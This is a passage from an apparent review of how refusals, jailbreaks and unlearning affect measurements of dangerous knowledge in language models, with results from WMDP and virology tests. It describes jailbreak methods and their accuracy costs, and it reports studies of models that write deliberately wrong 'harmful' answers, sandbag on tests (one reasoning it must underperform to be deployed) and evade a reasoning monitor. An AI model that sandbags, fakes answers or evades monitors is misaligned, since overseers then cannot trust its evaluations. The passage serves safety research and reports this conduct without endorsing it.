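| Qwen, examples | 74.6% | 67.3% | 54.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen, edited | 84.7% | 68.7% | 53.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama, original | 76.9% | 23.3% | 21.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama, rewards | 77.5% | 80.7% | 66.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama, examples | 2.4% | 46.0% | 30.9% | 98.3% |
| Llama, edited | 77.0% | 77.6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

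The original Llama gave valid harmful replies to 21.8% of requests, and the reward-trained version gave them to 66.4%. The reward training included no answers for the model to copy, so the extra valid replies probably drew on information it already had. This is the strongest support here for the claim that refusals hide knowledge, although a validity check is a lower standard than an answer key.

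The study also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding about harm and refusal. The reward-trained versions still answered harmful requests, yet when Kabir and Tiganj asked them to judge those requests, they rated them as policy violations about as strongly as the original models did. The versions trained on examples largely lost this ability.

### Models that agree to everything

The last column of the table shows why a model's willingness to answer should not be taken as evidence of knowledge. After reward training, Llama made up information about non-existent things 97.0% of the time, up from 16.0%. The reward-trained models also claimed to have completed actions they had no means of carrying out. A tester who counted only replies would therefore greatly overestimate how much such a model knew.

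Removing a model's refusals doesn't always make it invent more answers. The edited Llama complied with 77.6% of harmful requests but made up answers slightly less often than the original. Kabir and Tiganj also gave the reward-trained Llama a little more training, rewarding it for saying when it could not do something. Its rate of made-up answers fell to 2.0%, while it still complied with 75.6% of harmful requests. How often a model complies with harmful requests can therefore change independently of how often it makes up answers.

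Altering a model can also damage it. The Llama version trained on examples could barely do school maths, so a low score from that version would be weak evidence about the original's knowledge. Anyone who removes a model's refusals to measure its knowledge should also test it on harmless subjects before and after, as OpenAI did with GPQA.

Kabir and Tiganj studied only two small models and did not repeat the training runs, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models. They also caution that they did not fully match the training settings for rewards and examples, which may explain some of the damage.

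### How developers get past the refusals

A developer can avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only model. Anthropic did this for some of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It ran its automated tests of chemical and biological risk on a helpful-only version of the model and on several versions from different stages of training, and reported the highest score on each test. It also used a helpful-only version to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The card's other results come from the final model with its safeguards in place, unless otherwise specified.

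Reporting the highest score reduces the chance of underestimating the model, but it biases the estimate slightly upward. If several versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance, the highest score will tend to overstate their ability.

OpenAI handled refusals differently in its tests of GPT-6 Astra's biological knowledge. It calculated a second score that counted every refusal as a correct answer. The table gives both scores for three of the tests, along with the expert score that OpenAI uses as a threshold.

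| Test | Original score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

The adjustment doesn't affect whether the model passes the threshold on the first two tests, but it does on the third. That test has 60 questions, so the scores amount to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers that OpenAI then counted as correct.

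The second score is an upper limit, because the model may not have known all 16 answers. Each question has four options, so if the model had guessed on those 16, it would have got about four right, for a total of 70%. If it had done as well on them as on the other 44, where it got 38 right, its total would have been about 86%. The expert threshold lies between these two estimates, so we can't tell from the score whether the model matches experts on this test.

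The adjustment also makes it harder to compare models, because a model that refuses more often gets a higher adjusted score even if it knows no more. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on a SecureBio virology test. The expert average on that test was 22.1%, the same as for the test in OpenAI's table. Claude's score lies between Astra's two scores, so which model looks better depends on how one counts Astra's refusals.

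For open-weight models, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment should also cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore not only removed refusals but also trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's High capability level in either area.

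Testing this way is not always necessary. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 on cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version of o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

### Wrong answers on purpose

A model can also withhold an answer without appearing to refuse. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) examines replies that sound harmful but contain deliberate mistakes. The nail-varnish explanation of the vanishing coin could be one of these, written by a model that knew the real method.

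The researchers first gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and writing a harmless fake. Many models chose the fake, with no clear pattern as to which. GPT-5 almost never did, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were more likely to than Grok 3. The prompt included the option to fake and an argument for it, so the results don't show how often models do this unprompted. The paper cites only scattered reports of similar behaviour from other tests, including some by OpenAI and Anthropic.

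Next, Panfilov and colleagues told the models to write fakes and submitted them to eight automatic judges, including StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier. The fakes fooled all the judges to some extent, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, was fooled least, but the researchers attributed this to its tendency to miss harmful content in general.

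A jailbreak test would count such a reply as a success, although it gives no indication of whether the model knows the correct answer.

To establish that a model did know the answer, the researchers used school maths problems in two versions, one with a harmless theme and one with a harmful theme. They picked out the problems that each model could solve in the harmless version, then told the model to give deceptive answers to harmful questions. When it got the harmful version of one of these problems wrong, they could be fairly confident that it could have solved it. In the formula c = k × w × s, k and w were intact and the failure was in s.

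Panfilov and colleagues then tried to detect the deception with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states of models that were stating facts honestly or dishonestly. The table shows how well the probe separated deliberate errors from correct answers on the maths problems. The F1 score combines the share of deliberate errors the probe caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

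| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0% |

In the three largest models, the probe also flagged more than 99% of the fake answers to harmful requests, but less than 5% of replies to ordinary requests. The researchers adjusted QwQ-32B's hidden states along the direction the probe had found. Adjusting them one way reduced the share of deliberately wrong maths answers to 5%, and adjusting them the other way raised it to 96%. This suggests that the direction is involved in producing the deception.

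The probe still can't show that a model knew the correct answer to a harmful request. It detects signs that a model intends to mislead, and a model can try to mislead someone about a subject it knows nothing about. The maths problems avoid this difficulty only because the model had already solved them in another form. The method also needs access to hidden states, which outside testers rarely have for closed models.

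### Deliberately failing a test

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test to mislead the evaluator about what it can do. Panfilov and colleagues distinguish it from the fake answers they studied, which mislead a person making a harmful request.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes two experiments from that research. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

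OpenAI ran a similar experiment with GPT-6 Astra on WMDP. When it told the model to underperform, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, so a tester who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model knew by about 16 percentage points. Deliberate underperformance affects recall benchmarks as well as jailbreak tests, because a deliberately wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same as a mistake.

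A model's written reasoning may not reveal sandbagging either. OpenAI used another model to check Astra's reasoning for it. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

In all these experiments, the prompt gave the model a reason to underperform. They show that models can hide what they know, but not that they do so without such a prompt. Anthropic has looked for spontaneous cases, according to a passage that the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The company sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version of the model, and had another Claude model grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy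 and low helpfulness.

Anthropic reports that it found no sandbagging when it monitored Claude Opus 5's use inside the company. That is some reassurance, but OpenAI's results show that a monitor can easily miss sandbagging.

### When there is nothing behind the refusal

A refusal can also come from a model that doesn't know the answer. In Kabir and Tiganj's test using things that don't exist, the original Llama avoided making up an answer 84% of the time. Declining was the right response, because there was nothing to know. A test that counts every such reply as a refusal would mix admissions of ignorance with refusals to share real information.

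Whether a refusal is evidence of knowledge depends on how often a model refuses questions it can answer compared with questions it can't. In terms of odds,

odds that it knows, after a refusal = odds before × (refusal rate when it knows ÷ refusal rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 60% chance that the magician's model knows how a particular trick works. If the model refuses 95% of questions about tricks whether or not it knows the answers, the ratio is 1, and a refusal leaves the estimate at 60%. If it refuses 95% of the questions it could answer and 99% of those it couldn't, a refusal lowers the estimate only to about 59%. A refusal from a model trained to refuse the whole subject is therefore almost no evidence of whether it knows the answer.

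To find out more, the tester has to see what the model does when it doesn't refuse. In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused the tasks. The helpful-only version attempted them but fell well short of being able to run a campaign by itself, so the refusals were not hiding that ability.

Even when a model never refuses, a low score doesn't prove that it doesn't know the facts. The original gpt-oss never refused in Wallace and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, so unwillingness can't explain its results. In simulations of attacks on computer networks, it scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints, as did every other model they tried. But most of the failures they observed came from general problems with carrying out a long task, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. A model could make these mistakes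 and still do well on a written exam about computer security.

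## Whether jailbroken answers are as accurate as unguarded ones

A written exam can also mislead if the model answers the questions only because of a jailbreak. A developer can avoid this by testing a helpful-only version, but outside testers usually can't get one. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI says his team had no such version of most of the models it jailbroke. It therefore couldn't tell whether the answers it got were the best those models could give.

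If jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate, even a test that scores jailbroken replies strictly for correctness will understate what the model knows, because the jailbreak will have caused some of the wrong answers. If jailbreaks don't affect accuracy, the same test comes close to testing a helpful-only version of the model, and wrong answers are better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

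Early findings conflicted. Souly and colleagues reported in 2024 that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make a model less capable. But Nikolić, Sun and colleagues note in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) that results on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which models carry out harmful tasks step by step, showed little loss of capability, though for only one jailbreak.

### Making models refuse harmless questions

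Few people can judge whether a reply to a dangerous request is as good as the model could make it. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the original versions.

The researchers tested three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, on questions the models would normally answer. These included 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, some harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP. The researchers either gave the models a standing instruction to refuse questions on the subject or, for the two smaller models, trained them on examples of refusals. With the instruction, the 70-billion-weight model refused 99.6% of the school maths problems.

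With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on its existing safety training. They used another model to reword maths problems so that they mentioned weapons or crimes but kept the same numbers, and Claude refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. Strange wording alone might make a problem harder, so the researchers also wrote versions about subjects such as unicorns and potions, and took Claude's accuracy on those as its normal accuracy.

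Training a model to refuse could also make it less accurate, and that loss would look like an effect of a later jailbreak. The researchers found no sign of this. The smallest Llama model scored 83.6% on social science and humanities questions before it was trained to refuse maths, and 84.6% afterwards.

### Success rate, accuracy and tax

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on these models and calculated three quantities for each:

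success rate = questions answered ÷ questions asked

jailbroken accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions answered

jailbreak tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ base accuracy.

Base accuracy is the score of the original model, before the researchers made it refuse. The jailbreak tax is the share of base accuracy that the model loses when jailbroken. The formulas only make sense if a success is any answer in the requested format. The paper sometimes describes a success as a correct answer, but jailbroken accuracy would then always be 100%.

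These quantities correspond roughly to the factors in c = k × w × s. The success rate is w, the share of questions the model agrees to answer. If the model states a share s₀ of its known answers correctly in normal use and a share s₁ under the jailbreak, then its base accuracy is k × s₀, its jailbroken accuracy is k × s₁, and

jailbreak tax = 1 − s₁ ÷ s₀.

Since k cancels out, the tax measures the damage a jailbreak does but not how much the model knew beforehand.

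Suppose two more imaginary models refuse to explain magic tricks, and a tester jailbreaks both.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Success rate | 95% | 95% |
| Jailbroken accuracy | 40% | 38% |
| Jailbreak tax | 50% | 5% |
| Correct answers out of all questions | 38% | 36% |

For Model C, the tax is (80 − 40) ÷ 80, or 50%, and the overall share of correct answers is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. For Model D, the tax is (40 − 38) ÷ 40, or 5%, and the overall share is 0.95 × 0.38, or about 36%. The jailbreak produces almost as many correct answers from D as from C, although D's unguarded accuracy is half of C's.

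A tester who saw only the last row would think the two models were about equally knowledgeable. The tax is useful only alongside the base accuracy, because a tester who took a low tax as a sign of danger would worry more about D, even though a better jailbreak could get far more out of C.

A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, which limits how high the tax can go. Suppose a model normally gets 70% of four-option questions right, and a jailbreak cuts this to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The tax is 45 ÷ 70, or 64%, even though the model no longer shows any measurable knowledge. On a maths problem with no options, a guess is almost never right, so the tax can get close to 100%. A tax of 60% is therefore much worse on the WMDP questions than on the maths problems.

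The tax can also be misleading when a jailbreak rarely works, because it compares accuracy on the answered questions with base accuracy on all questions. Suppose a model normally gets 75% of all questions right, but 90% of the easy ones. If the jailbroken model answers only the easy ones and gets 75% of them right, the tax is zero, even though accuracy on those questions fell by 15 percentage points.

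### Large losses from some jailbreaks

The largest loss was on school maths, where one jailbreak cut the accuracy of the 70-billion-weight Llama model by up to 92%. The original model solved 93.9% of the problems, so the jailbroken model solved only about 8%.

In that attack, another language model rewrites the request until the target model answers. The researchers told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged. If it sometimes changed the question anyway, part of the loss in accuracy came from the target answering a different question rather than answering the original one less accurately.

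Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy much less. A counter-instruction telling the model to answer after all did not reduce its accuracy on maths or biosecurity. Retraining the model to answer, or showing it many examples of answers, had little effect on accuracy in either subject. The model had clearly kept its knowledge and maths skills, so the large losses came from the particular jailbreaks used.

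The biosecurity results are the most relevant to criminal knowledge, since these questions mostly test recall. The three Llama models had base accuracies of 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8%. On the middle model, retraining and the rewriting attack succeeded about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On the largest model, the most successful jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy the most. The many-examples method got the middle model to answer fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions, so its small loss of accuracy could partly reflect which questions the model answered.

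Across all the jailbreaks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much accuracy the model lost. Larger models didn't lose less than smaller ones, and harder maths didn't lead to larger losses. Under the rewriting attack, the 70-billion-parameter model lost over 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems and even more on school maths.

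Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell less, by up to 26%, when two jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the crime-themed maths problems. In one example, a model had to compare the earnings of two workers who carried cargo. It correctly answered 20 kilograms in the harmless version. When the cargo was contraband, the jailbroken model split the shipments between pay rates for no reason and answered 7. The question contained all the facts it needed, so the error was in its reasoning.

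If a tester tried only one jailbreak, their conclusion about a model could therefore depend on which one they chose. The middle Llama model would seem barely able to do school maths with the rewriting attack, but as good at it as usual with the counter-instruction.

### Smaller losses in newer models

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The Anthropic researchers collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers who had attacked the company's real safeguards. They used five multiple-choice science tests and five Claude models, and ran the most capable model, Opus 4.6, a second time at maximum effort, which lets it reason at length before answering.

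The table gives accuracy on the biology questions from WMDP, which depend most on recall, and on GPQA, which depends most on reasoning. The jailbroken scores are averages over the 28 jailbreaks, and the last column gives the average share of accuracy lost across all five tests.

| Model | WMDP, normal | WMDP, jailbroken | GPQA, normal | GPQA, jailbroken | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
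| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 77.8% | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7% | 83.5% | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 89.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. Much of Opus's loss came from one test, on planning how to copy pieces of DNA, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four tests, it lost about 3.5% on average.

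The DNA result is also the least certain of the five. All the normal scores on that test are consistent with a set of 33 questions, in which case 97.0% would mean 32 correct answers. A few lucky guesses in the normal run would noticeably exaggerate the loss, and averaging the jailbroken scores wouldn't correct for that.

The stronger models lost less accuracy partly because they were better at reading the questions. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguise the text with a code. When Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding the question correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Much of Haiku's loss therefore came from failing to read the questions rather than from losing knowledge of the answers. For Sonnet 4 and stronger models, the jailbreaks that didn't use codes reduced accuracy much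 less, generally by under 10%.

### Recall suffers less than reasoning

Zhu and colleagues ranked the tests by how much reasoning they require. Using no jailbreak, they compared each model's accuracy when it answered at once with its best accuracy when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised the average score by about one percentage point on WMDP and 25 points on GPQA, with the other tests in between.

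Averaged over all the models, jailbroken models lost 12.0% of their normal accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA. For the three most capable models, the losses rose fairly steadily with the amount of reasoning a test needed. For Haiku 4.5, the losses were high on every test, as would be expected if it often couldn't read the question. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive, because they had just five tests, which also differed in subject and length.

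If the pattern holds, it matters for measuring criminal knowledge, because a question about a single fact resembles WMDP more than GPQA. A jailbroken model may still recall facts but make mistakes in a plan that uses them, so a jailbreak test made mostly of requests for procedures would understate the model's knowledge more than one made of factual questions.

Jailbreaks also lowered scores in a preliminary experiment with longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 a set of 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved searching for information and delegating work to other copies of the model. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. With one, it lost 40% of that score on average, compared with 8–15% on the single-question tests. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% across the nine jailbreaks tested.

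The model often failed to stay in code as instructed, and a determined attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better, so the 40% figure is rough. But the model was a helpful-only version, so refusals probably don't explain the loss.

There is some evidence from outside the Claude family that general knowledge declines less than other abilities when a model's refusals are removed. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of removing refusals from the small open model Qwen3-4B. One lowered the model's average performance on seven tests by 11.8% and the other by only 0.6%. The more damaging method reduced the model's score for following instructions from 86.8 to 54.7, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 70.6 to 65.8. Both methods change the model itself, so they are closer to the retraining in Nikolić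 and colleagues' study than to the jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues'.

### How fair the comparison is

Zhu and colleagues' method could have overstated the accuracy of jailbroken models. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model, such as asking it to explain its reasoning or rule out wrong options, and reported only the best score. An attacker without an answer key couldn't pick the best prompt as reliably.

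However, Zhu and colleagues also define the normal score, without a jailbreak, as the best result from the same ten prompts. This raises both scores and gives the jailbroken models no obvious advantage. Comparing a jailbroken model's best result with the result from a single ordinary prompt would have hidden much of the loss in accuracy, since on GPQA the choice of prompt alone raised the average normal score from 53.7% to 78.5%.

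The way Zhu and colleagues counted unanswered questions doesn't explain their low losses either. They count these questions as wrong, which can only make a loss larger, whereas Nikolić and colleagues leave them out of jailbroken accuracy. Counting them as wrong would raise Model C's loss from 50% to (80 − 38) ÷ 80, or 52.5%.

The multiple-choice format is a bigger concern. In half of the ten prompting methods, the model first reasoned about the disguised question and then received the answer options in plain text, so a model that had understood only part of the question could still recognise the right option. Someone who wanted to know how a trick works would have no such list, and neither study measured how jailbreaks affect a model's ability to recall facts without one.

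All the questions were also harmless biology questions. Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak reduces accuracy as much on harmful questions as on harmless ones, but they didn't test this. A model that recognises a question as dangerous might deliberately answer it wrongly, as Panfilov and colleagues showed models can do, and a test with harmless questions wouldn't detect this.

The fall from 92% in one study to 7.7% in the other doesn't measure a year's progress, because the first figure is the loss from the worst jailbreak on one test and the second is an average over 28 jailbreaks and five tests. Nikolić and colleagues' highest figure for a Claude model was 26%, from a small model that was already old by 2026. The later study also didn't include the rewriting attacks that reduced accuracy the most in theirs, since it used only jailbreaks that don't need a second language model to write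 them. A frontier model might lose a lot of accuracy under those attacks too.

The better evidence that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken comes from comparing models within the later study, since they all faced the same jailbreaks and tests. However, only one family of models showed this trend, and the three Llama models did not. Gleave thinks scale is the more likely explanation for the difference between the studies, but says other differences between the models could also explain it. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other families.

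### Is jailbroken output mostly useless?

Some jailbreaks ruined a model's answers, but others left them almost intact, and an attacker who could tell the difference would choose one of those. Even in 2025, the evidence didn't support a general claim that jailbroken answers are mostly useless.

The later study shows that the claim doesn't hold for capable models answering factual questions. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort kept about 98% of its normal accuracy on WMDP, averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. One automated attack, originally from the UK AI Security Institute, lowered its performance by only 2% across the five tests. With three Claude models, the same attack also got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous exchanges.

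That attack was exceptional. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the current classifiers, and some of the complicated codes that often got past them reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The result for the 25 requests also shows only that the classifier didn't block the exchange, not that the replies were correct. Still, Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make it less capable.

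Gleave gives similar advice, and adds that even a weakened answer can help an attacker if it is better than what a model that is easier to jailbreak would provide. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that rates how useful each jailbreak's output is. A jailbreak scores lower if it produces many answers but only some work, and the attacker needs expert knowledge to tell which. Rating each case seems better than assuming that jailbroken output is always worse by some standard amount.

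The claim has more support for long tasks, where the preliminary results show heavy losses. It could also be true because models may have little expert criminal knowledge to begin with, a possibility Yan and colleagues emphasise. A low jailbreak tax is no evidence against that, since Model D kept 95% of its accuracy and still got most of its answers wrong.

For testers who have no helpful-only version, the tax offers a way to correct a jailbroken score. Rearranging the formula gives

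base accuracy = jailbroken accuracy ÷ (1 − jailbreak tax).

Suppose a jailbreak makes a model lose 20% of its normal accuracy on questions about the rules of card games, which the tester can measure because the model also answers them without the jailbreak. If the jailbroken model gets 48% of its answers about magic tricks right, its estimated normal accuracy on tricks is 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 60%. The estimate assumes that the jailbreak reduces accuracy by the same proportion in both subjects and doesn't get the model to answer mainly the easier questions about tricks. A developer could check both assumptions with a helpful-only version of the model, and Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such versions for this purpose.

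## How tests of criminal knowledge are built and what they found

A tester without a helpful-only version of a model can avoid jailbreaks by asking questions that the ordinary model will answer. Knowledge-recall benchmarks usually do this.

The best-known of these benchmarks concern weapons and hacking. Yan and colleagues' VENOM covers more ordinary crimes, such as making drugs and committing fraud.

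### Questions that stop short of the secret

A public test of the most dangerous facts would have to publish those facts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *The WMDP Benchmark* by testing related knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

To avoid publishing dangerous facts, Li and colleagues wrote questions about proxies for them, meaning knowledge that leads to the dangerous fact, lies close to it, or forms part of it. Magicians could use the same method to test whether a model knows how to saw an assistant in half without revealing the secret. They could ask about older illusions that led to the trick, similar tricks with less closely guarded methods, or one component, such as a box with a false bottom.

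Academics and technical consultants chose topics by describing the stages an attacker would go through in each field. They then wrote four-option questions about those stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Experts also removed questions they considered too sensitive, and every biology and chemistry question had two extra reviewers. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

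The test in the 2024 paper has 4,157 questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Later studies use a smaller set of about 3,670. Nearly half of the original cybersecurity questions involve interpreting code or network data, so a low score in that field may reflect weak reasoning as much as missing facts.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the public questions could stand in for more dangerous ones. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two open models did about as well on these as on the public biology questions. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute, at least in biology, though two models are a small sample.

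Models cannot refuse under this scoring method, because Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D a model rated most probable as its answer. In the formula c = k × w × s, this fixes w at 1. Testers who grade written answers may still get some refusals, but the questions' harmless wording keeps them rare. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model called CWM with three others. One of those, gpt-oss-120b, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, while the other three models tested refused none.

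### Removing knowledge instead of hiding it

WMDP was also designed to test unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge from a model. A jailbreak can extract dangerous knowledge that refusal training leaves in the model, but not knowledge that unlearning has successfully removed.

Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method called CUT. They first prompted the model as a novice in a subject and then as an expert, and used the difference between the two sets of hidden states as a direction representing ignorance. Next, they trained the model to minimise

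total error = forgetting error + α × retention error.

The forgetting error is small when the model's hidden states for hazardous text have moved in the direction of ignorance. The retention error is small when its hidden states for ordinary text have stayed the same. The number α sets how much weight training gives to keeping general knowledge.

The table shows the accuracy of two open models before and after unlearning. Random guessing would give 25% on every test. MMLU is the broad test of general knowledge.

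| Test | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Yi-34B, before | Yi-34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| WMDP chemistry | 44.2% | 40.5% | 54.4% | 50.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Biology and cybersecurity scores fell almost to the level of guessing. Chemistry, which the researchers did not try to remove, fell by only about four points. The method was less precise within biology, where it also removed harmless knowledge. Zephyr's score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%.

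A model that scores low after unlearning could still contain the knowledge without showing it in its answers. To check, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the right answers in the altered models' hidden states, and these did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak that quickly worked on the original Yi-34B produced only gibberish from the altered version, although the researchers tried it on just two questions.

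The knowledge was easier to restore with access to the weights. Another unlearned model recovered its performance on the cybersecurity questions after further training on cybersecurity text. The result doesn't show whether the training uncovered old knowledge or retaught the facts, but either would help someone who had downloaded the model.

A refusal test could give the same result for an unlearned model as for one that knows the answers but withholds them. WMDP can tell the two apart, and researchers still use it to do so. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tests a newer unlearning method on WMDP with the same Zephyr model and uses MMLU to check for lost general knowledge.

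### Leading models bunch together

GPT-4 already scored 81.6% on the biology questions in 2024, which left little room for later models to improve. The table compares its scores with those in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. GPT-4 was tested on the earlier, larger question set, so small differences between its scores and those of the other models may not mean much.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
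|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 59.7% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |

The margin of error for the last four models is about two percentage points in biology and four to five in chemistry. The biology test can therefore distinguish CWM from the others, but not Llama 4 Maverick from gpt-oss. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, reached only 89.9% at maximum effort in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

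Models still score further below the maximum in chemistry. Amazon's report *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) gives scores of 71% for Nova 2.0 Lite, 66% for Nova Premier and 63% for Nova 1.0 Pro. The test has only 408 questions, so the 5-point gap between the first two is hardly larger than the margin of error on either score.

Amazon describes WMDP as a measure of recall, though its four-option questions test only recognition. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a workable sequence.

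### Questions that experts usually get wrong

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025 by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is much harder. It tests knowledge of how to solve practical problems in virology experiments, which people often pick up by working in a laboratory. Like WMDP, it leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions.

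An expert score of 22.1% seems very low, but this is partly because of the scoring rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a version in which each question comes with four to ten statements, several of which may be correct. The score is

accuracy = questions with exactly the right set of statements ÷ all questions.

One wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a question has six statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The expert would get all six right 0.78⁶, or about 22%, of the time. With 90% accuracy on each statement, that would rise to about 53%. The gap between o3 and the experts may therefore reflect a smaller difference in how accurately they judged individual statements.

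Reflection tested its own Beam and 12 other open-weight models on the 107 questions in the July 2026 version that don't require images. Experts scored 21.1% on these. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third at 52%. With so few questions, differences of a few points between models could easily be due to chance, but the top models' lead over the experts is too large for that.

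The best open-weight models scored higher in 2026 than o3, a closed model, had a year earlier, although the two sets of questions were not identical. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, a closed model, scored 59% on a SecureBio virology test, slightly higher than the best open-weight models. SecureBio, which publishes its results on a public dashboard, says that leading models have passed its expert baselines and are still improving.

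The virology questions also require more reasoning than WMDP's. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, letting models reason before answering raised their average accuracy by about seven percentage points on the text-only virology questions, compared with one point on WMDP biology. A virology score is therefore a less pure measure of knowledge, but it may better indicate how well a model could help someone solve a problem.

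Some of SecureBio's newer tests are already becoming less useful for comparing models. One has 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. All 13 models in the Beam report scored between 48.3% and 61%, well above an expert reference score of 31%, and only one percentage point separated the top five.

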